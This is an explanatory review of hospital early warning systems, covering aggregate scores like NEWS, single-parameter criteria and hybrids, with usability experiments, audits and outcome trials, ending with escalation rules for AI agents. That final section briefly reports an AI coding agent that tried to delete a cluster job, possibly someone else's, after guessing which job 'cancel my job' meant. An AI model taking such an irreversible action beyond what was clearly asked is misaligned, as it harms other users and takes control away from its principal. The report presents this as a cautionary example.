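| Measure | NEWS of 5 or more | NEWS of 5 or more, or a red score |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 44% | 49% |
| Specificity | 88% | 84% |
| Observation sets that trigger | 650,041 | 897,913 |
| Share of admissions that trigger at least once | 44% | 58% |

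The number of sets that triggered an alert rose by 38%, close to the 40% in Portsmouth. Sensitivity rose by 5 percentage points, whereas choosing the same number of extra sets at random would have added about 3. The red score was therefore only modestly better than chance at finding patients the total had missed.

### Three answers to the red score problem

The Royal College of Physicians (2017) cited the Portsmouth figures when it lowered the red score's risk level in NEWS2. The change affected workload less than the new label suggests, because a red score still calls for an urgent review.

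The US Veterans Health Administration went further in its version of NEWS. As Gazmuri and colleagues describe it, one sign scoring 3 should not by itself lead to treatment or more frequent measurements when the total is 4 or less. Jarvis and colleagues suggested a compromise in which nurses would measure vital signs more often after a red score but would not call a doctor for that reason alone.

English guidance on sepsis gives the red score more weight. *Evaluating risk of severe illness or death in acute healthcare settings*, from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), covers patients with a suspected or confirmed infection. If one sign contributes 3 points, a doctor should review the patient and decide whether the infection is the likely cause. If it is, the patient's risk level goes up by at least one step from the level given by the total score.

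NICE did not have good evidence for how much extra risk a red score indicates in patients with an infection. In a separate recommendation for research, it calls the lack of data a "great concern". The Portsmouth study covered all adult inpatients, so a red score could indicate more extra risk in patients with an infection than the study's averages suggest.

Nobody in this debate proposes using red scores (single readings worth 3 points) alone. The Royal College of Physicians points out that a patient can reach a NEWS of 12 without one. For example, a patient who is alert but receiving extra oxygen, with a breathing rate of 22, a saturation of 92%, a systolic pressure of 95, a pulse of 120 and a temperature of 39.5°C, scores 2 points in each of six rows. A rule based only on red scores would miss this patient.

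### What a hybrid can do in theory

Hybrids could still work well despite the disappointing results for the red score. Suppose again that there are six independent signals, each standard normal in a stable patient. A designer can set the single limits to give a combined false alarm rate of 2.5%, and set the threshold on the sum to give the same rate. The overall rate is then below 5%, because some false alarms will cross both thresholds.

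Six limits together produce 2.5% false alarms if each has a rate of about 0.42%, which means setting each limit at 2.63 standard deviations. The sum has the same false alarm rate with a threshold of 1.96 × √6, or 4.80. If one signal rises by 3 standard deviations, it stays under its limit about 36% of the time, and the other five all stay under theirs about 98% of the time, so the limits miss about 35% of these patients and detect 65%. If all six signals rise by 1, the sum averages 6 and passes 4.80 about 69% of the time.

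The hybrid detects at least that many, since each half also catches some of the patients whom the other misses. The table compares it with the two pure rules and with a hybrid that allows the single limits only 1% false alarms:

| False alarms from single limits | False alarms from the sum | Each single limit (standard deviations) | One signal rises by 3 | All six signals rise by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
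| none | 5% | none | 34% | 79% |
| 1% | 4% | 2.93 | at least 53% | at least 76% |
| 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.63 | at least 65% | at least 69% |
| 5% | none | 2.39 | 74% | 40% |

Each pure rule does badly on one of the two patterns, while the even split detects at least 65% of cases in both. A designer who doesn't know how patients will deteriorate can choose the even split, which detects about 10 percentage points less than each pure rule on the pattern that suits that rule, and about 30 more on the other.

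The most extreme limits also add the most detection relative to what the sum loses. Giving the single limits 1% of false alarms raises detection of the one-signal pattern by at least 19 percentage points and lowers the sum's detection of the six-signal pattern by only 3. Raising their allowance from 1% to 2.5% adds another 12 points on the first pattern and lowers the sum's detection of the second by another 7.

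### Why the red score falls short, and where to put the limits

The red score does worse than this calculation suggests mainly because its limits are too easy to cross. In the six-signal example, lowering each single limit from 2.63 to 2 standard deviations would raise detection of the one-signal pattern from 65% to 86%, but it would also raise the limits' false alarm rate from 2.5% to 12.9%.

Some patients are past a red limit even when stable. The Royal College of Physicians notes that some people have naturally low blood pressure, and that fitness or heart medicines can slow the pulse. NEWS2's second oxygen scale reduced such alerts for some patients with chronic lung disease, but the limits for blood pressure and pulse have not changed.

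The calculation raises the sum's threshold to offset the alerts added by the single limits. When the working party added the red score to NEWS, it kept the threshold for the total at 5, so the red score could only add alerts. The calculation also doesn't account for how common each pattern is. If few patients deteriorate in only one sign, even well-placed limits will find few patients.

Jarvis and colleagues propose keeping a single-parameter trigger but making its limits more extreme than the readings that now score 3. A hospital could set each limit where the risk of a bad outcome matches the risk at a total score of 5. They did not work out or test these limits.

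New Zealand's national chart has limits of this kind. The Health Quality & Safety Commission (2018) sets two levels at which either a total or a single sign can trigger a response. At the first, a total of 8 or 9, or any sign in the red zone, means the patient is likely to deteriorate rapidly. At the second, a total of 10 or more, or any sign in the blue zone, means an immediately life-threatening illness. Wellington ICU's *Early Warning Score System* requires staff in Wellington to call the medical emergency team at once for either trigger at the second level.

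The blue zone begins just beyond the readings that score 3 points. Medical Algorithms' *New Zealand Early Warning Score (NZEWS)* gives 3 points each for a systolic pressure of 70 to 89, a pulse of 130 to 139, and a response only to voice or pain. A systolic pressure below 70, a pulse of 140 or more, or no response at all puts the patient in the blue zone.

NEWS2 prescribes the same response to systolic pressures of 85 and 65 if everything else is normal. On the New Zealand chart, only the pressure of 65 is in the blue zone.

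The best evidence on moving a single limit comes from Q-ADDS, the Queensland Adult Deterioration Detection System, which combines a total score with single limits and has three levels of response. Staff call a ward doctor for a total of 4 or 5 and a more senior doctor for 6 or 7. They call the medical emergency team for a total of 8 or more, or for any one sign in the chart's purple zone. The single limits are meant to catch one severely abnormal sign and to provide a safety net when observations are incomplete. Unlike NEWS, Q-ADDS also accounts for how much extra oxygen the patient needs.

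Campbell and colleagues tested different limits for systolic pressure and breathing rate on the Chicago records. Lowering the systolic limit from 90 to 80 reduced the share of admissions with an emergency team alert from 18% to 10%, a fall of about 45%. Sensitivity fell from 17% to 14%, a relative fall of less than a fifth. The old limit was almost the same as the one in NEWS, which gives a red score for a systolic pressure of 90 or below.

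The researchers cite earlier work that supports this. Low blood pressure prompts about 30% of emergency team calls, usually with no other abnormal sign, and fewer than 4% of the calls for low pressure alone lead to intensive care or to treatment that ward staff couldn't have given. With the limit at 80, staff would still call the emergency team for a patient with a pressure of 85 if other abnormal signs brought the total score to 8, or if they were worried.

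Moving a limit doesn't always have this much effect. Raising the upper limit for breathing rate from 30 to 36 made little difference to alerts or sensitivity. Designers therefore need to check each limit against outcome records. Moving all the limits outward by the same amount could reduce detection on one sign while preventing few alerts on another.

With the lower blood pressure limit, Q-ADDS triggered emergency alerts on 1.4% of observation sets, compared with 3.5% for NEWS at a total of 7. A larger share of its alerts came before a bad outcome (12.4% against 8.4%). But its sensitivity was lower (14% against 24%), and its first emergency alert typically came 20 hours before the outcome instead of 36. Q-ADDS relies on senior ward doctors to cover the patients its emergency alerts miss or flag later. A Q-ADDS total of 6 or more had a sensitivity of 26% and a specificity of 96%, about the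 same as NEWS at its emergency threshold. The stored records can't show whether patients do as well with a senior ward doctor as with an emergency team.

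## Experiments and audits of staff using the two systems

In the accuracy studies, a computer applied each rule to every reading without mistakes. On a ward, staff have to take the readings, record them, work out whether they meet the threshold for calling for help, and then make the call. Single-parameter criteria make the third step simpler because staff have no points to look up or add. This is an advantage on paper charts, but software can do the lookup and addition for a score, and most failures at the other steps affect both kinds of rule.

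### Finding abnormal readings on six charts

Horswill, Preece and colleagues (2010), in *Detecting abnormal vital signs on six observation charts*, tested how easily people can spot an abnormal reading. The participants were 44 novices from the University of Queensland and 45 doctors and nurses from a Brisbane hospital. Two of the charts were widely used in Australia: a single-parameter chart with yellow and red bands, and a multiple-parameter chart, which gives points for each sign and a total. Two more had no trigger. The last two were versions of the researchers' own chart, the Adult Deterioration Detection System (ADDS), which, like Q-ADDS, combines a points total with single limits.

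The researchers changed the limits on the single-parameter chart to match the others, so that any difference would come from chart design. Participants memorized the normal ranges and judged 48 cases, each with 13 sets of observations. Half the cases were normal, and the other half contained one abnormal reading, which participants had to identify.

Participants answered 24.6% of cases wrongly on the single-parameter chart and 24.2% on the multiple-parameter chart, compared with 9.8% and 11.7% on the two ADDS charts. Guessing would give an error rate of 50%. Doctors and nurses made about as many errors as novices. Participants were fastest on the ADDS charts and slowest on a chart that showed only numbers. The professionals tended to be quicker on the single-parameter chart than on the multiple-parameter one, but the difference was not significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

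Participants in this experiment had to find an abnormal reading, which is all that single-parameter criteria require, and did not have to work out a total. The near tie therefore shows that people can still spot an abnormal reading on a points chart, but not that the two rules are equally easy to use. Layout made a much bigger difference than the kind of rule.

The researchers were testing their own chart, but it also performed better among staff who used other charts at work. Christofidis (2015), in *Resolving contentious hospital observation chart design decisions using a behavioural experimental approach*, repeated the experiment with 101 doctors and nurses. The 64 who used the multiple-parameter chart in their own hospital still made about 1.6 times as many errors on it as on the better-performing ADDS chart.

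### Recording readings and adding up points

A second experiment tested the same charts in a simulated ward. In Horswill, Preece and colleagues (2010), *Recording patient data on six observation charts*, 34 medical students and 44 doctors and nurses copied readings from a screen beside each of six mannequins. They worked in the evening, in dim light, with recorded coughing and talking in the background. They had two minutes for each set of readings, so the experiment did not measure speed. The table combines the results of both experiments:

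| Chart | Wrong answers when looking for an abnormal reading | Readings recorded wrongly | Scoring boxes filled in wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADDS with blood pressure table | 9.8% | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| ADDS without the table | 11.7% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Single-parameter | 24.6% | 1.1% | no scoring |
| Multiple-parameter | 24.2% | 2.3% | 2.8% |
| Partly graphs, no trigger | 31.2% | 0.6% | no scoring |
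| Numbers only, no trigger | 32.6% | 0.2% | no scoring |

The charts that were easiest to fill in were also the hardest to read. The single-parameter chart had about half as many recording errors as the multiple-parameter chart, but the difference was significant in only one of two statistical tests.

Horswill and colleagues multiplied the success rates for each step to estimate an overall error rate of 25.4% for the single-parameter chart and 28.0% for the multiple-parameter chart. Scoring errors account for most of this small difference. Without them, the multiple-parameter chart's error rate falls to 25.9%.

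The researchers concluded that the results did not support fears of frequent errors with points systems. But their percentages are error rates for individual boxes, and one wrong box can make the total wrong. Each set of observations on the multiple-parameter chart had seven scoring boxes, six for vital signs and one for the total. If errors were independent, a 2.8% error rate per box would mean that about 18% of sets contained at least one error. The same calculation gives about 9% and 5% for the two ADDS charts. The true percentages are probably lower, because errors tend to cluster in the same sets and the same people.

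### How the scoring layout affects speed and accuracy

Christofidis then varied only the layout of the points. In an experiment published in 2015, 47 psychology students with no experience of hospital charts each worked out 162 totals on three versions of the ADDS chart. One version grouped the rows for recording each sign's points at the bottom of the page. Another had a row beneath each sign. The third had no such rows, so participants added the points in their heads and wrote down only the total.

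Participants got 4.1% of totals wrong without rows, 6.5% with separate rows and 6.8% with grouped rows, although the researchers had expected more errors without rows. They also took 6 to 8 seconds less per set without rows, a reduction of around 40%. A likely reason is that their eyes did not have to keep moving between the readings and the boxes.

Participants made more errors looking up points than adding them. With grouped rows, they looked up the wrong points for at least one sign in 5.2% of sets and added incorrectly in 1.8%. They chose the wrong points for only 0.65% of individual signs, but each total depended on eight signs, so a larger share of sets contained an error. Counting abnormal signs, as Binary NEWS does, would make the lookup simpler.

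Participants made errors more often and took longer as the correct total rose. Paper scoring is therefore least reliable for the sickest patients. Most errors were about one point, which is harmless in the middle of a band but can prevent an emergency call at its edge. Without rows, 2.9% of participants' totals were too low and 1.2% were too high.

Participants had to produce a total with all three of these layouts, so none of them removed scoring. A factorial experiment published in 2016, which tested every combination of three design features, included a group without scores. It analysed data from 188 students who looked for abnormal readings on eight versions of the ADDS chart. Half saw correct points and totals already filled in, and the other half saw the letter U, for "unrecorded", in their place, so neither group had to calculate anything.

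Students who saw the scores were faster and made fewer errors. But each abnormal case again contained only one abnormal reading, so the points for individual signs practically revealed the answer. The result supports showing staff correct points that someone else or a computer has worked out, but it doesn't show that a total is easier to use than a list of limits.

Colour helped most when there were no scores. Students without scores were 3.9 seconds faster with coloured bands behind the readings than with a separate table of limits, and their error rate was 2.2 percentage points lower. With scores, the bands saved only 0.7 seconds and made no significant difference to errors. Students also did better with readings drawn as dots than written as numbers, mainly without scores. A hospital can use coloured bands and dots with either kind of rule.

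All these experiments took place away from real patients. None asked staff to decide whether to call a team for the same patient under each rule, which would be the most direct test of how usable the two rules are.

### Scoring errors on real wards

Audits have found more scoring errors than the experiments did. Kolic, Crane and colleagues (2015), in *Factors affecting response to National Early Warning Score (NEWS)*, found an incorrect NEWS in 18.9% of patients and an inadequate clinical response in 25.9%, as reported by Difonzo (2019) in *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems*. Scoring errors were more common at higher scores, as in the layout experiment.

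*Factors affecting the clinical response to National Early Warning score triggers* (Kolic, McCartney and colleagues, 2014), a conference abstract apparently from the same audit, gives more detail about the responses. It covers 200 patients in their first 24 hours on an acute medical ward in London. All of the 7% who scored 5 or more (about 14 patients) received an inadequate response, as did 31% of patients with lower scores. Responses were inadequate more often at weekends (56%) than on weekdays (32%). The abstract gives an overall rate of inadequate responses of 27%, but the subgroup figures imply about 36%, so the exact rate is uncertain.

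Other figures in Difonzo's review are much worse. In one simulation, only 11% of trained nurses calculated the Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS) correctly. But 53% of the trained nurses measured the patient's breathing rate, compared with 25% of untrained nurses. Training in a score may therefore improve care even when nurses get the total wrong, by prompting them to take readings they would otherwise skip.

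Van Galen and colleagues found a correct MEWS for only 1% of the measurements they examined from the 48 hours before patients went to intensive care. Many nurses probably never calculated a score, since arithmetic errors alone are unlikely to explain so low a rate. Ludikhuize and colleagues found that nurses calculated MEWS properly 70% of the time on wards that required measurements three times a day, but only 2% of the time on other wards. A ward's routine can evidently matter far more than the difficulty of the arithmetic.

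### Whether two people get the same answer

Simple rules also produce more consistent decisions. At a non-university hospital, four raters applied MET criteria, MEWS and a simpler points score called ASSIST. They took readings from 114 ward patients to test whether different raters got the same result, and from 45 patients to test whether the same rater got it twice.

Raters agreed only fairly well on total scores, but they agreed better on whether a patient should trigger a call. Percentage agreement was highest for the MET criteria, followed by ASSIST and then MEWS.

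Part of that advantage may come from how rarely the MET criteria trigger a call, because raters agree by chance more often when a rule triggers less often. If two raters each flagged 3% of patients at random, they would still agree on about 94% of all patients, because both would leave most of them unflagged. If they each flagged 20% at random, they would agree on only 68%.

Correcting the raters' arithmetic improved agreement between raters but did not make individual raters more consistent. Some of the disagreement evidently came from the readings. If one nurse counts a pulse as 139 and another counts it as 141, they can reach different decisions under either kind of rule.

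### What software fixes and what it leaves

NEWS2 charts are now often electronic, according to *The Scope of Nurses' Assessment of Deteriorating Patients in Coronary Care Units*. Software that looks up and adds the points removes the scoring errors found in the experiments and audits, and the seconds staff spend on scoring. It also removes most of the 2.6-point gap in overall errors between the single-parameter and multiple-parameter charts in Brisbane. The argument that scores are too complicated for busy nurses is therefore much weaker in hospitals with electronic charts.

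Software cannot add points for a reading that nobody took. Difonzo cites a study in which 77% of patients who suffered an adverse event had at least one vital sign missing from their records. Staff were especially likely to leave out the breathing rate. Most studies that checked for it found it in only 14% to 17% of records. If a computer treats a missing breathing rate as normal, it can add the points correctly and still produce a score that is far too low.

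Late entry causes a similar problem. If a nurse writes readings on a scrap of paper and types them in an hour later, the computer alerts staff an hour late, whether it adds points or checks single limits. Sena, Dacomi and colleagues (2024), in *Early warning score an early warning tool*, set out to study late and incomplete entries at a hospital near Milan because nobody there knew how common they were.

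The person who receives a total also can't tell from it what is wrong. A doctor who hears "NEWS 7" learns only how ill the patient seems to be, whereas "systolic pressure below 90" would show them what to look at first. On the ADDS chart, 17 different combinations of points add up to 8, even before considering which sign earned which points. A patient with a 5 and a 3 from two signs may need quite different treatment from a patient with a single point from each of eight signs.

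Staff do not always pass on the detail missing from an aggregate score. Wong and colleagues, also in Difonzo's review, studied messages between nurses and doctors before patients moved to intensive care, and only 45% of the messages included two or more vital signs. Software can fix this fairly easily by showing the points for each sign beside the total. A single-parameter alert has the opposite weakness, because it identifies one sign but may not show that several others are also getting worse.

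### When the alert is right and nobody acts

Correct scoring is useful only if staff respond, and they often fail to respond even when the rule involves no arithmetic. In the MERIT trial, the records showed a call for only 30% of patients who met the calling criteria before going to intensive care. Across nine studies in Difonzo's review, calls were late or missing for 21% to 57% of patients with documented calling criteria. The studies defined failure differently from the London audit of NEWS responses, so the figures are not directly comparable.

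The reasons for missed calls had little to do with calculation. In one study, the most common reason, given in 51.8% of cases, was that bedside staff thought they had the situation under control. In a survey of Canadian nurses, 75.9% said they would contact the responsible doctor before calling the team, and 15.4% feared criticism for calling.

Better monitoring does not guarantee a response. Tirkkonen and colleagues found that Finnish wards with automated monitoring documented the breathing rate more often than ordinary wards (75% against 17%). Yet staff on the automated wards failed to call the team for 81% of the patients studied, compared with 53% on the ordinary wards. This is partly because the researchers counted a failure only when a recorded reading was past a limit, so wards that took fewer readings had fewer chances to be counted as failing.

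How alerts reach staff may also matter. *Predicting Patient Deterioration*, a review of digital tools, describes a randomized trial with 19,116 patients in which a computer sent real-time alerts to the nurse manager. The alerts were highly specific, but they changed neither the share of flagged patients who moved to intensive care nor the share who died. In a smaller, non-randomized study, a computer checked patients every five minutes and sent MEWS alerts to pagers, and appropriate calls to the emergency team increased.

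## Patient outcomes after hospitals adopt either system

Nobody appears to have run a trial that randomly assigns some hospitals to single-parameter criteria and others to an aggregate score, which would show directly whether the more accurate rule saves more patients. The existing trials compare one kind of system with usual care. The two main ones found no significant benefit, though both were too small to rule out a modest one.

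### MERIT and single-parameter criteria

The main trial of single-parameter criteria is MERIT, reported in *Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system* (MERIT study investigators, 2005). It randomly assigned 12 Australian hospitals to introduce a medical emergency team and 11 to continue as usual. The 12 hospitals used the same calling criteria as Liverpool. After a two-month baseline period, they spent four months teaching staff when to call, with the criteria on posters and attached to ID badges. The trial then compared outcomes over six months.

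Staff in the 12 hospitals with the new team called an emergency team 8.7 times per 1,000 admissions, compared with 3.1 in the control hospitals. But patients did not clearly benefit, according to a critique of the trial by Chrysochoou and Gunn (2006). The combined rate of cardiac arrest, unexpected death and unplanned intensive care was 5.31 per 1,000 admissions with the new team and 5.86 without it (p = 0.640), and none of the three outcomes differed significantly on its own.

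The investigators had calculated that 18 hospitals would give them a 90% chance of detecting a 30% reduction. Bad outcomes were rarer than expected and hospitals varied more, so the investigators later estimated that they would have needed more than 100 hospitals. Outcomes also improved in both groups. According to *Six year audit of cardiac arrests and medical emergency team calls*, arrests fell from 2.08 to 1.47 per 1,000 admissions and unexpected deaths from 1.63 to 1.11. One possible reason is that control hospitals sometimes sent their cardiac arrest teams to deteriorating patients who had not yet arrested.

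The trial also tested the criteria under poor conditions. Patel and Gillon report that only 19% of the relevant patients in the intervention hospitals had a complete set of observations. The protocol for a later children's trial, *Evaluating processes of care and outcomes of children in hospital (EPOCH)*, notes that fewer than half of MERIT's urgent intensive care patients had met the calling criteria, and that staff called the team for only 30% of those who had. If both figures describe the same group, fewer than 15% of the patients who went urgently to intensive care had both met the criteria and had a team called for them.

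*Do medical emergency teams improve the outcomes*, a commentary in the Canadian Medical Association Journal, suggests that a more sensitive rule might have helped, but a new rule would not have fixed the missed calls. *Effect of the medical emergency team on long-term mortality following major surgery* describes a hospital that spent 12 months preparing staff. It had 48.7 calls per 1,000 surgical patients, 5.6 times MERIT's rate, and long-term mortality among those patients fell. MERIT may have tested too weak a version of the system, although the call rates are not quite comparable because patients recovering from major surgery probably need more calls than the average patient.

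### The Belgian trial of NEWS

*The introduction of a rapid response system in acute hospitals* (Haegdorens, Van Bogaert and colleagues, 2018) reports the closest equivalent trial for an aggregate score. In its stepped-wedge design, every group started with usual care and switched to the new system at a different time, in random order. The new system combined NEWS with a medical response plan and SBAR, a standard format for reporting a patient's situation, background, assessment and recommended action. Nurses had four hours of training. Fourteen hospitals took part, and the final analysis covered 28 wards in seven of them, with 34,267 admissions under usual care and 35,389 under the new system.

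| Outcome per 1,000 admissions | Usual care | NEWS system | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected death | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.82 (0.34–1.95) |
| Cardiac arrest | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.71 (0.33–1.52) |
| Unplanned intensive care | 6.5 | 10.3 | 1.23 (0.91–1.65) |

None of the adjusted differences was significant. The raw rate of unexpected death halved, from about 51 deaths to about 25, but in a stepped-wedge trial most of the usual care comes early and most of the new care comes late, so other changes over time could explain part of the fall. A simple before-and-after study of the same wards could not have separated those changes from the effect of NEWS. After the researchers adjusted for time and for differences between groups, the estimated reduction in the odds of unexpected death was only 18%, with a confidence interval from a two-thirds reduction to almost a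 doubling.

The rise in intensive care admissions is hard to interpret. Both trials counted these admissions as bad outcomes, but a trigger that works may lead to more and earlier admissions. A combined outcome like MERIT's can therefore hide a benefit if arrests fall while transfers rise.

A later analysis of 24 of the wards, *An intervention including the national early warning score improves patient monitoring practice*, was more favourable and found that fewer patients died under the new system. It is weaker evidence than the main result because the researchers planned it after the trial. They also examined whether mortality was linked to how well staff followed the protocol. Such a link could arise even if the protocol had no effect, because staff may find it harder to keep up with the required measurements for the sickest patients.

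### English hospitals that changed to NEWS

*Type of Track and Trigger system and incidence of in-hospital cardiac arrest* (Hogan, Hutchings and colleagues, 2020) is the largest comparison of trigger systems. Hogan and colleagues asked 106 English hospitals which system they had used in each quarter from 2009 to 2015, and combined the answers with a national audit of cardiac arrests. The data covered about 13 million admissions and 22,057 ward arrests. Of the 106 hospitals, 52 switched to NEWS, 42 used another system throughout and 12 used NEWS throughout.

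Hospitals using NEWS had 9.4% fewer ward arrests than hospitals using another system (95% confidence interval 4.6% to 13.9%), after adjustment for patient mix, season and the general trend. Hospitals with electronic systems had 9.8% fewer than those with paper ones, after the researchers accounted for NEWS. Arrests were already falling by 7.4% a year, so the difference linked to NEWS equals about 15 months of that decline.

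This study mostly measured the effect of replacing a local system with a national standard, so it does not show that scores work better than single limits. All 106 hospitals had some kind of track and trigger system, and Hogan and colleagues put every system other than NEWS into one group, whatever its type. Many of those systems were probably scores too, since British hospitals had been writing their own for years. The training and attention that came with the change could explain the benefit.

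Although there were fewer arrests, NEWS was not linked to any difference in overall hospital survival or in survival after an arrest. This may be because the audit counted only arrests that a resuscitation team attended. If an alert prompts doctors to agree with a dying patient not to attempt resuscitation, the count falls even though the patient still dies. Such an agreement can spare the patient a futile and distressing procedure.

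The study also could not have detected a realistic effect on deaths. The arrest rate was about 1.7 per 1,000 admissions, so a 9.4% reduction means about 0.16 fewer arrests per 1,000. Even if every prevented arrest saved a life, the gain would be about a tenth of the margin of error in the survival estimate, which was more than 1.5 per 1,000.

### Why the reviews seem to disagree

Scott, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)*, reviewed 20 studies that compared patients treated with and without NEWS or NEWS2. Eleven had usable mortality data, and pooling them gave an odds ratio of 0.79 (0.66–0.94), or 21% lower odds of death with either score. The reviewers rated the certainty of this evidence as low.

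Seventeen of the 20 studies were uncontrolled before-and-after studies, and only these showed a significant reduction in mortality. Many compared different times of year, such as January to June with July to December, so seasonal illness could explain some of the difference. The only randomized trial, the Belgian one, showed no clear effect, and neither did the two non-randomized studies with comparison groups, one of which was by Hogan and colleagues. When Scott and colleagues left out studies published only as conference abstracts, the odds ratio changed to 0.91 (0.78–1.07) and was no longer significant. None of the studies reported that NEWS harmed patients.

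A 2021 Cochrane review covered early warning and rapid response systems of all kinds but excluded uncontrolled before-and-after studies. Its four randomized trials, with 455,226 patients, suggested little or no difference in hospital mortality, again with low certainty. The two reviews' findings differ mainly because they included different kinds of study.

In the Cochrane review, the adjusted odds ratio for the combined outcome of arrest, death and unplanned intensive care is 0.98 (0.83–1.16). It comes from a single trial, almost certainly MERIT. The interval is consistent with a reduction of up to 17%, but not with the 30% that MERIT's investigators hoped to find. MERIT may therefore be more informative than its critics suggest.

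Single-parameter systems also have promising before-and-after results. Patel and Gillon cite studies in which arrests fell after hospitals introduced these systems, despite the low sensitivity of the criteria. They also describe a randomized trial in which a system for deteriorating patients reduced hospital deaths but lengthened stays. That trial is the best sign that such systems can save lives, but it took place in a single British hospital.

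In August 2026, Pospíšil, Friessová and colleagues summarized 21 systematic reviews in *Efficiency of Early Warning Scores in Adult Emergency Department and Inpatient Populations*. They found that early warning scores predict deterioration reasonably well but that their effect on patients remains uncertain.

### Copenhagen's switch from single criteria to a score

Hospitals that replaced one kind of rule with the other should offer the most direct comparison. Bispebjerg Hospital in Copenhagen replaced its single-parameter system with a score based on NEWS in May 2012, when it had already had a medical emergency team for several years. The published studies cover only the period after the switch, so they cannot show whether patients did better or worse.

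*Early warning score challenges and opportunities in the care of deteriorating patients* (Petersen, 2018) shows how an early warning score system failed. It reviewed 144 arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned intensive care admissions from the first half of 2013. Staff had followed the protocol fully in only 12 cases. The score flagged 106 of the patients at 6 or higher, the level at which a doctor should come urgently, but only 44 of them had an adequate response on record. Among patients who went on to have a cardiac arrest, only 5 of 27 had one.

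These numbers make the system look worse than it was, because the review left out patients whom staff rescued in time. Even so, the main problem seems to have been how staff responded to the scores, rather than the score's sensitivity. In group interviews, nurses told Petersen that they rarely notified doctors about scores of 3 to 6, partly because so many patients had them and a doctor's visit seldom changed the treatment. They never called the emergency team just because the protocol required it.

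The switch also changed what staff were supposed to do. Under Bispebjerg's new protocol, a patient whose only points were 3 from one sign needed only a visit from the doctor on call, even if the old criteria would have led to an emergency call. A visit by the team or a senior doctor became mandatory at a total of 9. Even with before-and-after figures, it would have been hard to separate the effect of the scoring from the effect of the new response rules.

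Rigshospitalet, a larger hospital in the same city, does have figures from both periods. Creutzburg, Isbye and Rasmussen (2021), in *Incidence of in-hospital cardiac arrest at general wards before and after implementation*, found 1.13 ward arrests per 1,000 admissions in 2006–2011 and 1.11 in 2013–2018, after the hospital adopted NEWS. The rate ratio was 0.98 (0.86–1.11), which seems to rule out a large reduction but is compatible with the 9.4% reduction found in England. Creutzburg and colleagues do not say what rule the hospital used before 2012, and they describe emergency teams as part of the same reform, so this study does not cleanly compare a score with single criteria either.

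### From a better alert to a better outcome

An alert helps only if someone acts on it and the action works. Suppose that two rules produce the same number of false alarms, but one flags 32.5% of bad outcomes in advance and the other flags 50%. These are roughly the sensitivities of the Liverpool limits and NEWS in Portsmouth. Suppose also that staff call for help after 30% of the correct alerts, as in MERIT, and that a call prevents the bad outcome one time in four (an invented figure):

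| Rule and response | Flagged | Staff call | Call succeeds | Bad outcomes prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less sensitive rule | 32.5% | 30% | 25% | 2.4% |
| More sensitive rule | 50% | 30% | 25% | 3.8% |
| Less sensitive rule, twice as many calls | 32.5% | 60% | 25% | 4.9% |

The more sensitive rule prevents about 50% more bad outcomes than the less sensitive one, but the total is still small. A hospital would prevent more by keeping the less sensitive rule and persuading staff to call twice as often. The gain from a better rule also depends on how staff respond to alerts, and there is no gain if nobody acts on them.

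Sometimes almost nobody acts on the warning signs. In *Testing effectiveness of the revised Cape Town modified early warning and SBAR*, Kyriacos, Burger and Jordan (2019) randomized hospitals in Cape Town to use a points chart with SBAR or to continue as usual. Staff with the new chart called for help for only 2 of the 45 patients who had a vital sign at the most serious level, compared with 11 of 81 in the other hospitals. This was a small pilot, and the difference may be due to chance, but the chart clearly did not solve the problem of staff failing to call for help.

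A patient may also be no better after the team's visit. Sørensen and Petersen (2015), in *Performance of the efferent limb of a rapid response system*, followed up 253 emergency team calls at Bispebjerg. A day later, 58 of the patients (23%) were still on the ward with scores high enough to trigger another call. Of the 81 who went to intensive care, 22 had waited at least four hours. A more accurate trigger could not have helped these patients much, because the team had already seen them.

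Changing how an alert reaches the team may help more. *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients* reports on two British wards that began sending automatic alerts to the response team. Cardiac arrests fell from 14 to 2, and hospital mortality fell from 8.1% to 6.5%. This was another before-and-after study, and the fall in mortality was barely statistically significant. In the American trial, by contrast, accurate alerts went to a nurse manager and did not change outcomes. Scott and colleagues found a larger fall in mortality where hospitals introduced NEWS as part of a package, often with a standard plan for calling a team, than where they introduced the score alone.

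Such packages make it difficult to tell which part worked. To isolate the rule, a trial would have to give both groups the same team, training and monitoring, and change only the trigger. With MERIT's control rate of 5.86 bad outcomes per 1,000 admissions, the trial would need about 15 million admissions under each rule to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the first two rows of the table. That is more than twice the number in Hogan and colleagues' whole study, even before allowing for differences between hospitals. A smaller trial could measure how quickly a skilled clinician reached patients who needed one, but faster help would not prove that more of them survived.

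## Escalation rules now used or tested in AI agents

An AI agent is usually built on a large language model and carries out a task in steps, using tools that might search files, run commands, change records or send messages. The principal sets the goal but does not choose each step, so the agent can misread an instruction or do irreversible damage. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's post about its coding agent, describes a user who typed "cancel my job". The agent looked through the jobs on a computing cluster, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to someone else.

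Stopping to ask would have prevented that mistake. But every question takes up the principal's time, and an agent that always asks saves no work. Designers therefore write escalation rules, which take the same forms as hospital triggers. A rule can have the agent escalate when any one condition is met, when the combined level of risk is high enough, or by a hybrid of the two.

### Any one condition is enough

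Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, gives a formula with three conditions. The agent escalates if

confidence is below a limit, or the action is irreversible, or the cost is over budget.

This works like the Liverpool list. If the confidence limit is 80%, an agent that is 82% confident in an action goes ahead even if the action would use 95% of the budget and take a week to reverse, because none of the three conditions is met.

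*A2H* (2026), a proposed protocol for messages from agents to people, lists similar triggers. An agent contacts a person if its confidence in the next action is below a threshold set by the designer, if the action has irreversible effects such as deleting a database or transferring funds, or if it is stuck in a loop or has reached its step limit. The agent's message must include why it stopped, what has happened so far and what it needs, which gives the person more context than a doctor gets from hearing only "NEWS 7".

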